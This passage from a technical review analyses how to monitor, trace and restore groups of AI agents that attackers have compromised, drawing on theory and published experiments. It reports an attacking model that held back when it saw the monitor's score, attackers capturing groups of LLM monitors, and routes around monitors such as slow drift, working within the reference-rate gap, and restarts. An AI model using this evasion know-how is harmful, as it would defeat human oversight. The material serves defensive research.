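The limit on harm follows from the alarm not having sounded. While M is below 1/α, every individual score must be below H/α, because the average of H positive numbers is at least 1/H of the largest. One of the tested rates lies close to the rate of harm actually observed. If the observed rate were far above p₀, the score for that nearby rate would be too large. Working this through gives

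$$\text{excess events} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}H\left(\log\frac{H}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right)} + 1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}$$

where the excess is the number of harmful events above p₀ times the number of tasks carried out. The 1 at the end covers the event that sets off the alarm. The proof requires at least eight tasks.

The limit holds for every sequence of events, not just on average. It holds even if the attacker knows the rule, sees the current score and changes tactics after every task. It also holds however slowly the attacker acts, which makes the theorem directly relevant to induced drift.

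With p₀ = 0.225 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 22 excess events in 100 tasks and 257 in 10,000. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the excess per task falls from about 22 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable because the number of harmful events varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 42 over 10,000 tasks at a rate of 0.225. Even a single check at the end would have to allow about 69 extra events to keep false alarms to 5 per cent. Singh's limit is nearly four times that, partly because the monitor checks after every task and partly because the proven bound is loose. For 100 tasks, by exact calculation, the best possible attack causes 13.73 excess events on average, well below the proven limit of 21.57. Against a monitor that tests only one rate (0.88), the best attack causes 35.22.

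### The gap below the reference rate

All these numbers count harm above the reference rate. If an agent normally causes harm less often than that, an attacker can raise its rate to the reference, and the monitor will treat the result as normal. Suppose the true rate without an attack is 0.20 and the reference is 0.225. The gap of 0.025 allows another 250 harmful events in 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Limit above the reference | Gap below the reference | Total |
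|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.6 | 2.5 | 24.1 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 25 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 257 | 250 | 507 |
| 100,000 | 878 | 2,500 | 3,378 |

The gap accounts for most of the harm an attacker can do in long deployments, though it hardly matters in short ones. It works like the allowance in a cumulative sum, and slow drift can easily stay within it. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent would cause about 2,000 harmful events without an attacker and up to about 2,507 with one.

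The operator can shrink the gap by setting the reference closer to the true rate, but has to know the true rate first. Singh's 0.225 comes from a simulation of cooperating robots, in which two robots came closer together than a chosen distance in nine of 40 runs without an attack. In a later set of runs without an attack, this happened in six of 39, a rate of 0.154. The difference could easily be chance, but if the second figure is right, the gap is about 0.07, which allows roughly 700 extra events in 10,000 tasks.

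Measuring a rate near 0.2 to within one percentage point takes about 6,000 tasks, and the operator has to be sure that nobody was attacking the agent during them. If the operator sets the reference rate below the true rate, the false-alarm guarantee fails. An operator who is unsure will therefore tend to set it high, which lets an attacker do more harm before the monitor raises an alarm.

### A live test

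Singh also ran the monitor against an adaptive attacker in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. The agent, GPT-4.1 mini, did banking tasks. The attacker, another language model called GPT-5.6 Luna, chose before each task whether to use a fixed hostile instruction. It had access to the monitor's exact rule, the current score and the outcome of every earlier task. A violation was an unauthorised transfer to the attacker's account or a change of password. Each condition had 48 matched runs of up to 24 tasks, with p₀ and α both set to 0.05.

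| Condition | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no monitor | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Attack, many rates tested | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 |
| Attack, one rate tested (0.5) | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 |
| No attack, both monitors | 0 of 48 | 0.00 | 24.00 |

The monitor cut violations by 68 per cent, but it also cut the number of tasks carried out by almost half. Most of the improvement came from stopping early. At the unmonitored rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The remaining drop, to 3.81, seems to have come from the attacker being more cautious. It used the hostile instruction in 68 per cent of tasks under this monitor, compared with 99 per cent without one.

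Singh calculates that a better attacker, whose instruction works half the time, could achieve 5.62 violations per run against this monitor, compared with the 3.81 that GPT-5.6 Luna achieved. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of the monitor's accuracy, because the agent committed no violations when nobody attacked it, while the reference rate allowed a violation in one of every 20 tasks.

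The theorem provided no useful guarantee at this length. For 24 tasks with these settings, the formula permits about 12.4 excess violations, more than the 10.8 the attacker caused without a monitor. The monitor worked better than its guarantee, but it had little effect in even shorter deployments. When Singh replayed recorded attacks through the monitor, the average number of violations fell from 2.00 to 1.56 for attacks of four tasks and from 1.72 to 1.58 for attacks of eight. Somebody who uses an agent for only a few important tasks would gain little from the monitor.

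### Records the attacker can't touch

The limit applies only to harmful events that the scorer records correctly. This was easy in the banking test because software could check each account's final state against a precise rule. Many attacks on agents have outcomes that are much harder to score. In AgentLAB, for example, the purchase of a $49.99 T-shirt looked normal. If the scorer misses half of all harmful events at random, about twice as many can pass before the alarm.

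The records also have to be out of the attacker's reach. They can't come from the agent's own reports, since a false memory may affect the reports as well as the work. Bank statements, delivery notes or a separate check by a person would be safer, but they take longer, and the agent may go on doing harm in the meantime.

Every event also adds the same amount to the count, whether an agent steals £10 or £1 million, so 22 excess events could be trivial or ruinous. Singh accepts that the protection does not cover irreversible harm done before the alarm, and recommends restricting what an agent can access as well as monitoring it.

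### Restarts and fleets

The theorem requires the agent to stop permanently after an alarm. If the operator restarts it and resets the score to its starting value, the attacker gets a new allowance. Ten separate deployments of 100 tasks, each with a new score, could let through up to 216 excess events, whereas one continuous deployment of 1,000 tasks could let through at most 74. Proactive recovery would have the same effect if it reset the monitor whenever it restored the agent. The proof doesn't require that reset, because the limit holds however the agent's behaviour changes. The operator can therefore restore the agent on a schedule without resetting the score.

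An attacker who moves between agents benefits in a similar way. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with 100 tasks and its own monitor. By Singh's exact calculation, the best attack on one agent gains 13.73 excess events on average, so an attacker who could reach all of them in turn would gain about 1,370. No single agent would look much worse than bad luck could explain. If the company instead fed all 10,000 outcomes into one monitor, the limit would be 257 excess events.

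Pooling the records requires a central store that receives every agent's outcomes and that no agent can alter. It also makes each alarm far more disruptive, because a single alarm, true or false, stops all 100 agents. With separate monitors, false alarms would stop at most five agents on average.

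## A group of agents captured by a minority and then restored

After an alarm stops a group of agents, the operator has to restore them to proper working order. Castro and Liskov could restore servers one at a time because a restored server ran the correct program whatever the others were doing. But agents that read each other's decisions may pick up the bad behaviour again. Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested this in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* by placing attackers in a small group, waiting for the others to follow them, and then removing the attackers.

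### Twelve agents and one alert

The twelve agents all run Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and act as security monitors. They all judge the same alert about data leaving a company's network. An agent can escalate the alert, which keeps it open for a person to review, or dismiss it as harmless. In each round, the software draws 12 random pairs. The agents in a pair choose without seeing each other's choice, and then each records both choices in a memory that holds its last five interactions. According to their instructions, an agent earns 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for differing.

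For the first 15 rounds, every agent is honest. The experimenters then replace some of them with attackers that always dismiss the alert. The group counts as captured if, at the end of each of three consecutive rounds, at least 75 per cent of the honest agents most recently chose to dismiss the alert. When six honest agents remain, the threshold is five.

Most of the tests use a borderline alert in which the data went to an approved backup company and the records match, so dismissing it isn't clearly wrong. An agent deciding alone dismisses this alert with a probability of about 0.34, while a group without attackers dismisses it at a rate of about 0.54. For a nearly identical alert with one minor log entry missing, the figures are 0.39 alone and 0.26 in a group. Someone who tested the agents only individually would have expected groups to treat the two alerts similarly.

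A written rule protected the agents far better than their own judgement did. When the instructions required agents to escalate the alert because an approval record was missing, honest agents dismissed it about 1 per cent of the time without attackers and 5 per cent of the time with six attackers arguing for dismissal. The captures are therefore evidence that a minority can sway a close decision, but not that it can make agents abandon a clear rule.

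### Forecasting the shift from attack-free logs

Magistrali and Shani wanted to predict, before any attack took place, how far attackers would shift a group. They used logs from the attack-free rounds of 12 runs. By chance, an agent's memory in these rounds contains anywhere from zero to five dismissals by its partners, so they could estimate how likely an agent is to dismiss after each number of dismissals, d. They call this response curve g(d).

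Suppose honest agents dismiss at rate m, and k of the N agents are attackers. The probability that a remembered partner dismissed the alert is then roughly

$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m + k}{N}$$

If the five memories are independent, honest agents will next dismiss at the rate

$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$

The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m, since a group at that rate keeps reproducing it.

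With two attackers, the forecast dismissal rate was 0.599 and the measured rate was 0.606. The attackers raise the average number of remembered dismissals from about 2.7 to 3.3, which corresponds to a higher dismissal rate on the response curve. The forecasts for four and five attackers were about as accurate, and Magistrali and Shani finalized all three before running the attacks. Their pass mark, an error of at most 0.05, was lenient enough that guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed. But the average error of that guess is 0.029, compared with 0.006 for the forecasts.

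An operator could use this method to estimate a group's exposure without staging an attack, but would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the logs. Setting the reference rate in Singh's monitor has the same requirement.

Letting the agents read each other's reasons cut the increase in the dismissal rate caused by six attackers from 14.0 to 2.8 percentage points. However, it also raised the rate without attackers from 55.9 to 62.0 per cent, so the groups were captured about as quickly as before.

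### Replacing, neutralising or removing the attackers

The recovery tests used six attackers and the borderline alert. Once a group was captured, the experimenters either replaced the attackers with new honest agents with empty memories, neutralised them in place by making them honest but giving them memories from the captured group, or removed them and let the six honest agents continue. Each treatment had four runs.

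| Treatment | Rounds observed | Final dismissal rate | Runs within 0.05 of their own earlier rate | Runs that left capture | Runs captured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 55 | 0.522 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neutralised | 60 | 0.546 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Removed | 90 | 0.535 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

All three averages ended near the attack-free rate of about 0.54, but individual runs did not always return to where they started. Every run left the captured state within nine rounds, but after removal, all four runs re-entered it between rounds 48 and 56.

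That looks like a relapse, but groups can also meet the definition of capture when there are no attackers. In a separate experiment, Magistrali and Shani followed six honest agents in attack-free groups of twelve for 60 rounds, and the six met the same definition in three of six runs. If this happens at a steady rate, the probability of at least one such episode in 90 rounds is

$$1 - 0.5^{90/60} \approx 0.65$$

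and the probability that it happens in all four runs is about 17 per cent. The second captures are therefore weak evidence that the attackers left anything behind.

Removal may still be the worst of the three treatments, because it leaves a smaller group. In attack-free groups of 12, 24 and 48 agents, the variance of the average decision was roughly inversely proportional to group size. If the same holds below 12, the average decision of six agents would have about twice the variance of that of twelve, and would cross the threshold more often. Four runs per treatment, observed for different lengths of time, are too few to show whether removal is in fact worse.

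A longer attack did not make recovery harder. In another test, the experimenters replaced the six attackers after 5 or 30 rounds, with eight runs of each. After 30 rounds of recovery, the dismissal rate was 0.529 following the short attack and 0.531 following the long one. With the second alert, the rates were 0.253 and 0.229. That gap was slightly larger than the researchers had allowed for, but the rate was lower after the longer attack, and a lasting effect would have made it higher.

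When Magistrali and Shani repeated the original replacement test with eight runs, the final average matched the forecast, but only four runs returned to within 0.05 of their own earlier rate. The group average also never stayed near its earlier level for five rounds in a row, so they classed the result as inconclusive.

### A single stable state

The fitted response curve may explain the recovery. For any number of attackers, it has only one self-sustaining dismissal rate, and a group that starts above or below that rate moves towards it. Attackers raise this stable rate, and it falls back when they leave. If the curve had a second stable rate, a group could get stuck there after the attackers left.

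To rule that out, Magistrali and Shani calculated the most that F can change when m changes:

$$|F'(m)| \le 5\,\max_d |g(d+1) - g(d)| = 0.904$$

One more remembered dismissal raises an agent's probability of dismissing by at most about 18 percentage points, the largest step in the curve. Each update multiplies the gap between two groups with different starting rates by at most 0.904, so the gap shrinks by at least 9.6 per cent. Near the attack-free rate, it shrinks by more than half with each update.

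The margin is thin: when the researchers resampled their logs, the 95 per cent range for this bound ran from 0.783 to 1.021. A value above 1 wouldn't prove that a second stable rate exists, but the argument could no longer rule one out. The largest step is also estimated from the least data, 185 decisions by agents with five dismissals in memory.

The bound also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The experiments used a temperature of 0.7. The calculated bound rises to 1.03 at 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2, because agents that choose less randomly respond more sharply to what they remember. Magistrali and Shani did not test groups at those lower temperatures. Even a reliable bound would apply only to the fitted curve, which simplifies how the agents behave.

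### A memory that forgets by itself

Each agent takes part in two interactions per round on average, so it replaces all five entries in its memory in about two and a half rounds. After the attackers leave, their choices can survive only if honest agents keep copying them from each other. New entries push out the record of the attack, so no one has to clean it up. With longer-lived memory, however, Yang and colleagues warn that a poisoned entry can lead to a lasting attack.

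Groups with longer-lasting records can behave very differently, even with the same model. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of six agents, one of which promoted an invented claim. The honest agents kept a running summary of what they had learned, searched a small simulated web and published articles supporting the claims they accepted. The experimenters removed the dishonest agent after round 5. By round 10, the share of honest agents that accepted the claim had changed by at most 0.8 percentage points with either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B.

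Correcting the claim worked better than withdrawing its source. In a related test, 84.4 per cent of honest agents accepted the claim when nobody corrected it. Articles refuting the claim reduced this share to 57.1 per cent, and a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 27.8 per cent.

Memory only partly explains the contrast with the security monitors. The claims in Yu and colleagues' study concerned things that don't exist, so the agents had no independent evidence to correct them, while the monitors reread the facts of the alert before each decision. The effect is not confined to small models, however. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, found that in groups running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, false testimony kept spreading through honest agents after the liar had left.

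The recovery experiment has other limits. It used one small model, because the Qwen, Phi and Gemma models that Magistrali and Shani screened gave nearly certain answers to most of the alerts, which left too little variation to forecast. Its agents conformed because their instructions rewarded conformity. Most conditions had only four to eight runs. The experimenters also knew which agents were the attackers and could stop them all at once, but an operator would have to find them first.

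### When a group stays changed

Short memories do not guarantee recovery. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 agents with no memory. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which of two opinions it supported. The experimenters then added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them.

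The outcome depended on the topic. On gender self-identification versus biological sex classification, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's view, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the experimenters added 225 stubborn agents, more than four times the size of the group, but the group returned to its original view once they left.

De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with two numbers. If m is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A, then the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

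$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right)$$

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. A group can remain stuck on the side it would not normally choose only if β is greater than 1 and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. A 63 per cent majority for the opposite view is just enough to cancel a leaning of that size. If the agents' leaning is stronger, the group recovers.

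An agent without memory effectively starts afresh every time it answers, so restarting it achieves nothing. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 4 per cent of the time when all the others support B. If an operator restored such agents one by one, nearly all of them would rejoin the wrong majority. Castro and Liskov's recovering servers could rely on the others because fewer than a third were faulty, but in a captured group the majority is wrong. The operator would probably have to restore many agents together, or keep the restored ones from seeing the rest until enough of them were ready. De Marzo and colleagues did not test either approach.

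Their results also suggest that Magistrali and Shani's choice of model favoured recovery. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, followed the majority less strongly and got stuck on fewer topics. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the 100 topics met the conditions for getting stuck, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. However, these agents chose between bare labels, with no evidence to weigh or task to complete, and rewording the question changed whether some topics met the conditions.

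Other experiments confirm that results from one kind of group don't transfer easily to another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that stubborn agents mostly stopped groups from agreeing and hardly moved their average opinion. The operator of such a group would see cooperation break down, which is easier to notice than a quiet change of policy.

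### Tracing the source and replaying the work

When the operator doesn't know who the attackers are, recovery has to begin with an investigation. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for agents working on a shared task. The system turns the record of their work into a network. Each point is one agent in one round, and the links show which earlier messages and states it relied on. One model scores every reply for risk. A second starts from the three riskiest points and follows the links to find where the harm may have spread. A third checks each suspicious point and identifies the earliest harmful ones as sources.

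PropGuard then repairs the sources, for example by cleaning a poisoned memory or fetching a tool's result again, and reruns all the later steps that depended on them. The table compares this method with just removing the harmful parts, in groups of randomly connected agents. The percentages show how often the group as a whole withstood the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Harmful parts cut out | Sources repaired and later steps rerun |
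|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Hostile tool results | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Repair did better each time, probably because removing an agent's contribution also removes its useful work. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, so the advantage may be only four to six tasks per attack. An earlier system, *INFA-Guard* (2026), replaces the agents it identifies as attackers and corrects the replies of the agents they influenced. Against poisoned memory in the same groups, it left 12.3 per cent of agents compromised, compared with 7.7 per cent for PropGuard and 45.7 per cent with no defence.

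Tracing matters because the agents that look most suspicious may be victims. In one memory attack, all three starting points chosen by risk score were honest agents that had been misled. PropGuard still found all the true sources by following the links backwards. It also repaired one innocent agent, which did no harm in that case because the agent produced the same answer again.

The tests were easier than most real investigations. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini and normally worked for only three rounds before the defence was applied. The model that follows the links was trained on simulated attacks whose true path the researchers knew. An attack spread over months would leave a much longer record, possibly with parts missing.

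Cleaning a memory can also damage it. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests the repair of poisoned agents. The repairs removed the harmful content in 86.3 per cent of cases but preserved the harmless memories the agent needed in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in about 56 per cent.

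## How far the mobile adversary's assumptions fit AI agents

Castro and Liskov could guarantee that their file server would keep working because its replicas met certain conditions. The table compares six of those conditions with the published attacks and experiments on AI agents.

| Assumption | Cases that bear on it | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A node is either faulty or correct | Yang and colleagues' agents usually ignored untuned hostile text, even after retrieving it. AgentLAB's shopping agent bought the right shirt at a bad price. | Poor |
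| Few nodes are faulty at once | One web page with a button like those Microsoft found can reach thousands of assistants. In Magistrali and Shani's groups, attackers won over most of the honest agents. | Good for isolated agents, poor for agents that read the same pages or each other's decisions |
| Recovery keeps pace with compromise | Crescendo takes a few turns, AgentLAB's attacks take minutes and a poisoned link takes one click. No case measures an attack spread over months. | Poor for fast attacks, unknown for slow ones |
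| Recovery restores a clean state | A new conversation leaves nothing of Crescendo behind. Copies of a false memory can outlast the original, and repairs in *MemSecBench* often destroyed useful entries. | Good without persistent memory, poor with it |
| Failures are not strongly correlated | Ahad and colleagues' three agents all followed one false policy in a shared store. AgentLAB's success rates differed widely between models. | Poor for agents that share a model or a store, better for a mixture |
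| Correct nodes give matching outputs | Magistrali and Shani's honest agents split over a borderline alert, but nearly always agreed when a written rule settled the matter. | Poor for judgements, good for clear rules |

Evidence on slow attacks is lacking because little research has tested for them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, from April 2026, examined ten security benchmarks and found none that tested slow drift or attacks across sessions. Benchmarks since then have covered later sessions, but not drift over weeks or months.

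### The case for the model

Attackers of AI agents have shown some of the powers that the mobile adversary model assumes. They can adapt, as in Singh's live test, where the attacking AI held back when it could see the monitor's score. They can also hide, sometimes with little effort.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep their memory, instructions and settings as files on the user's own computer. Once a hostile document has taken over such an agent's decisions, the agent itself writes a false entry in these files, using its own permissions. At the operating system level, this looks like a routine change, with the same program editing the same file in the same way. Detectors that covered most of the attacks also flagged much of the agents' legitimate work, and more selective ones missed whole types of attack.

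Servers have the same problem. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) points out that a compromised program can imitate a correct one. Restoring every agent on a timer avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which agents look suspicious. It also replaces an unpredictable number of false alarms with a regular workload that an operator can plan for.

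There is less evidence that attackers move from agent to agent as the model assumes. The April survey cites an experiment in which one agent passed on a hostile image that went on to compromise more than a million others. This is more like an epidemic than an intruder who gives up one machine to take the next, because nothing limits how many agents are compromised at once. If the number of compromised agents doubled every day, it would pass the limit of 10 in a group of 31 within four days, well before a fortnightly reset.

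### Does gradual compromise fall outside the theory?

The survey argues that classical fault tolerance does not apply to networks of AI agents because the agents' outputs vary, nobody can verify their reasoning, and they go wrong gradually, which defeats the "threshold-based detection" that it says the classical theory assumes. It adds that the theory requires a fixed, known number of faulty agents, whereas the real number changes as an infection spreads. It cites a paper by Jo and Park, which it says proves that agents with variable outputs need new methods of verification.

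Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, offer no such proof. They present a protocol in which some agents answer a question, others score the answers, and the software picks the answer with the best combined score. They assume that every agent is either honest or Byzantine and that most are honest. They don't discuss gradual compromise.

The claim is also weak on its merits. The threshold in the classical theory is a limit on the number of faulty machines, not a level of suspicious behaviour that a machine has to reach. A Byzantine machine may behave in any way, including almost correctly, and Castro and Liskov's replicas recover even when no one has detected a fault.

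Suppose an attacker begins to corrupt one new agent every two days in a group of 31, and each agent takes months to go badly wrong. If an agent counts as faulty from the first small change and is reset to a clean state every 14 days, no more than about seven are faulty at once. The slow attack is easier to survive than a fast one because each reset comes before the agent has changed much. The number of faulty agents can also change, as long as it stays below the limit, because Ostrovsky and Yung designed the mobile model for that situation.

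Gradual change causes trouble when it affects every agent together. Suppose all 31 agents drift by 1 per cent a week because they read the same altered source, and nothing resets them. If any change makes an agent faulty, all 31 are faulty in the first week and the theory offers no guarantee, although they have done almost no harm. If an agent becomes faulty only when it is off by 20 per cent, there are no faults for 18 weeks and 31 in the nineteenth. The trouble comes from the common cause and from classing agents only as faulty or not faulty, and it would remain if the drift were faster.

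### Honest agents that disagree

The survey's point about variable outputs is better supported. Comparing answers worked for Castro and Liskov because correct replicas return the same result, but two honest agents asked to write a report will write different ones. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) notes that it is unclear how guarantees for deterministic programs carry over to language models. In its tests, one Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse.

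Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to groups with 15 honest agents each, all running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The agents had to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50 while attackers tried to prevent agreement. According to classical theory, there is a method that guarantees agreement with up to seven attackers present. The agents often failed to agree when there were two attackers, and sometimes when there were none.

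Anand and Pappas then added a filter from classical distributed computing that removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed in ten trials when the filter removed six proposals from each end.

| Attackers | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

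So at least part of the classical theory transfers, if ordinary software outside the agents applies it. The filter also worked without being given the exact number of attackers. But these attackers proposed extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade it by staying within the range of values that honest agents propose.

Slow drift can stay within that range. Suppose a group sets a spending limit each week, and honest proposals are up to 2 per cent above last week's figure. The filter would let the limit rise by 2 per cent every week. A cumulative sum with a 2 per cent allowance would miss the same rise.

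Judgements are harder to filter than numbers. When honest agents disagree more, a dishonest one can change the result with less exaggeration. In one of Jo and Park's examples, eight honest evaluators running models from four companies gave the same correct answer scores ranging from 19 to 100 out of 100. Its combined score was 55.6, while a wrong answer got 83.0. When Jo and Park added hostile evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest answer until there were seven of them. With seven, it chose the hostile answer, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

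### Faults that can end

In Anand and Pappas's tests, attackers remain attackers for the whole run. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, allow for some recovery. They divide Byzantine agents into adversarial ones, which ignore the protocol, and faulty ones, which follow it but give wrong answers. They call the faulty ones "temporary" Byzantine agents because other agents may correct them.

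In their protocol, each agent scores its neighbours' answers with its own model. It discards answers it rates below its own, up to a set number, and revises its answer using the rest. It ignores how confident the neighbours say they are. An earlier protocol relied on those statements, and its accuracy fell sharply when an attacker always claimed to be certain.

Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker. Over six rounds on 500 mathematics problems, the weak agents improved from 43 to 60 per cent correct in one network layout. On common-sense questions, they stayed at about 50 per cent. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the weak agents improved from 63 to 78 per cent, but the strong ones fell from 78 to 68 per cent.

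An agent with a false memory differs from a weak model that gets a sum wrong. Every question in these tests had one correct answer, and no agent carried a false memory from one question to the next. A poisoned agent might accept a correction and later retrieve the same false entry. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may give low scores to correct answers and remain stuck in its error. An agent that mistakes a false entry for company policy could easily do the same.

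### Shared models and shared memory

Suppose each of 31 agents has a 5 per cent chance of holding a false entry at any given time. If these chances are independent, the probability that more than 10 agents hold one at once is

$$\sum_{k=11}^{31}\binom{31}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{31-k} \approx 1.6\times10^{-7}$$

or about one in six million. If all 31 agents read the same store, and that store has a 5 per cent chance of containing a false entry, the probability is one in 20. Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between.

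Castro and Liskov proposed running independently written versions of the service to make failures less correlated. Using different models and separate stores should help agents too, since an attack that works on one model often fails on another. But while two versions of a file server return the same file, two language models often disagree even when neither has been compromised, so mixing models may make their outputs harder to compare.

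### When every backup contains the false entry

Chen and colleagues found that backups survived their attacks and restored all the corrupted files if the operator kept the backups where the agent could not write. The operator still has to know which backup to trust, a problem Chen and colleagues leave unsolved. They also tested only single changes, although their list of attack patterns includes "slow-drip" writes spread over a long period.

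Suppose an operator backs up an agent's memory every seven days, starting on day 0, and keeps each backup for four weeks. A false entry gets into the memory on day 3, and somebody finds it on day 40. The remaining backups, from days 14, 21, 28 and 35, all contain the entry. The only clean backup, from day 0, expired on day 28.

The operator could have used that clean backup for 25 days after the attack, but it took 37 days to find the entry. If backups are b days apart and a false entry goes unnoticed for L days, the operator can be sure of having a clean one only by keeping each for K days, where

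$$K \ge L + b$$

Here that means 44 days. But the operator doesn't know L in advance, and L is longest for the best-hidden entries. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, can keep memories for 365 days, so covering the whole period would take 372 days of weekly backups.

Each version of an agent's memory builds on the last, so a false entry can carry over into all later ones. Restoring the latest backup on a timer would not help, because it would bring back the false entry each time and also lose recent work. Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments started with an empty memory, which gave them a known clean state, but an agent that has worked in an office for two years may have no earlier state that anybody checked.

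When an agent drifts gradually, no day clearly counts as the last clean one. By the time the purchasing assistant's limit has reached £1,260, restoring the oldest backup from the last four weeks would only bring it down to about £1,040.

### Resetting to a reviewed baseline

The operator doesn't need to know when the attack began if it keeps one version of the memory that a person has read and approved, and resets the agent to it on a schedule. Nobody then has to detect anything, which restores the main advantage of proactive recovery. But every reset erases what the agent has learned since the review. If an assistant learns 20 useful things a week and is reset every four weeks, it never knows more than 80 things beyond the approved version, compared with 1,040 after a year without resets.

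A reviewer could add good new entries to the baseline before each reset. At one minute per entry, that takes 80 minutes every four weeks for one agent and about 41 hours for 31 agents. Some false entries read like ordinary notes or company policy, so the reviewer may approve one, and each reset would then reinstall it. A baseline that is too small is also a risk, because agents with few harmless memories are easier to poison.

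Several researchers are trying to remove the harm without losing what the agent has learned. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the same wrong answer about a button on a web page in three memory entries, at different levels of detail. One repair method deleted all three entries, but the agent then worked out the same wrong answer. A full reset lost useful context and led to a different wrong answer. The paper's own method deleted the entries and reran the steps that had produced them, which gave the right answer and kept every harmless memory, though this is only one case.

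*memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 hostile entries of five kinds. It scores each repair as

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

ER measures how much hostile content the repair removed, UR how much useful memory it kept, and RR how well it prevented the hostile content from returning. Wiping the store scores zero because it leaves no useful memory, and doing nothing scores zero because it removes no hostile content. The best of seven procedures deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64.

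No automatic procedure could remove a hostile instruction embedded in a true and useful memory without also destroying the useful part. *memorywire*'s tool sets such entries aside for a person to check. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) also observes that poisoned and useful memories can be closely connected, and proposes suppressing suspicious entries gradually. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that even a thorough deletion may not last, because harmful content can reappear from summaries, search indexes and copies.

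### Models between fixed faults and a mobile adversary

A defender can also choose a weaker adversary model. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* uses a hybrid one, in which each machine has an application part that may fail in any way and a protected part that controls recovery and can only crash. For an AI agent, the model and its memory would be in the application part, and the timer, backups and monitoring records would be in the protected part. This keeps an attacker from interfering with the reset, but doesn't help the operator choose a clean state to restore.

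*Beyond Leaderless* (2026) distinguishes temporary from permanent damage. Its adversary can crash a limited number of machines at a time, and can crash others once those recover. It can also corrupt machines permanently, up to a fixed total over the whole run. An AI agent that is offline for a reset would count as crashed, while one whose memory nobody can clean would count toward the permanent total. If that total were 10, the guarantee would end with the eleventh such agent, even if it took years to reach that number.

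### FlipIt: a price on every takeover

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) limits the attacker by cost. Three of the four researchers worked for RSA, a security company that had suffered a long, hidden attack. The paper's first recommendation is to design systems assuming that attackers will repeatedly gain full control. In its game, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time, at a cost, and neither sees the other's moves until making one. Each player's benefit is their share of time in control minus the average cost of their moves.

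Suppose the defender resets an agent every δ days, and each takeover costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule takes over, on average, halfway between two resets and keeps control for δ/2 days. The attack therefore doesn't pay if

$$\delta < 2k$$

An attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after each reset and keep control for all δ days, so the defender needs δ < k. Suppose a takeover is worthwhile only if it gives the attacker more than four days of control on average. Weekly resets are then enough if the attacker can't predict them, but resets on a known schedule have to be less than four days apart.

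Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can also draw the intervals between resets at random from an exponential distribution. The expected wait for the next reset then doesn't depend on when the last one happened, so an attacker gains nothing by learning that time.

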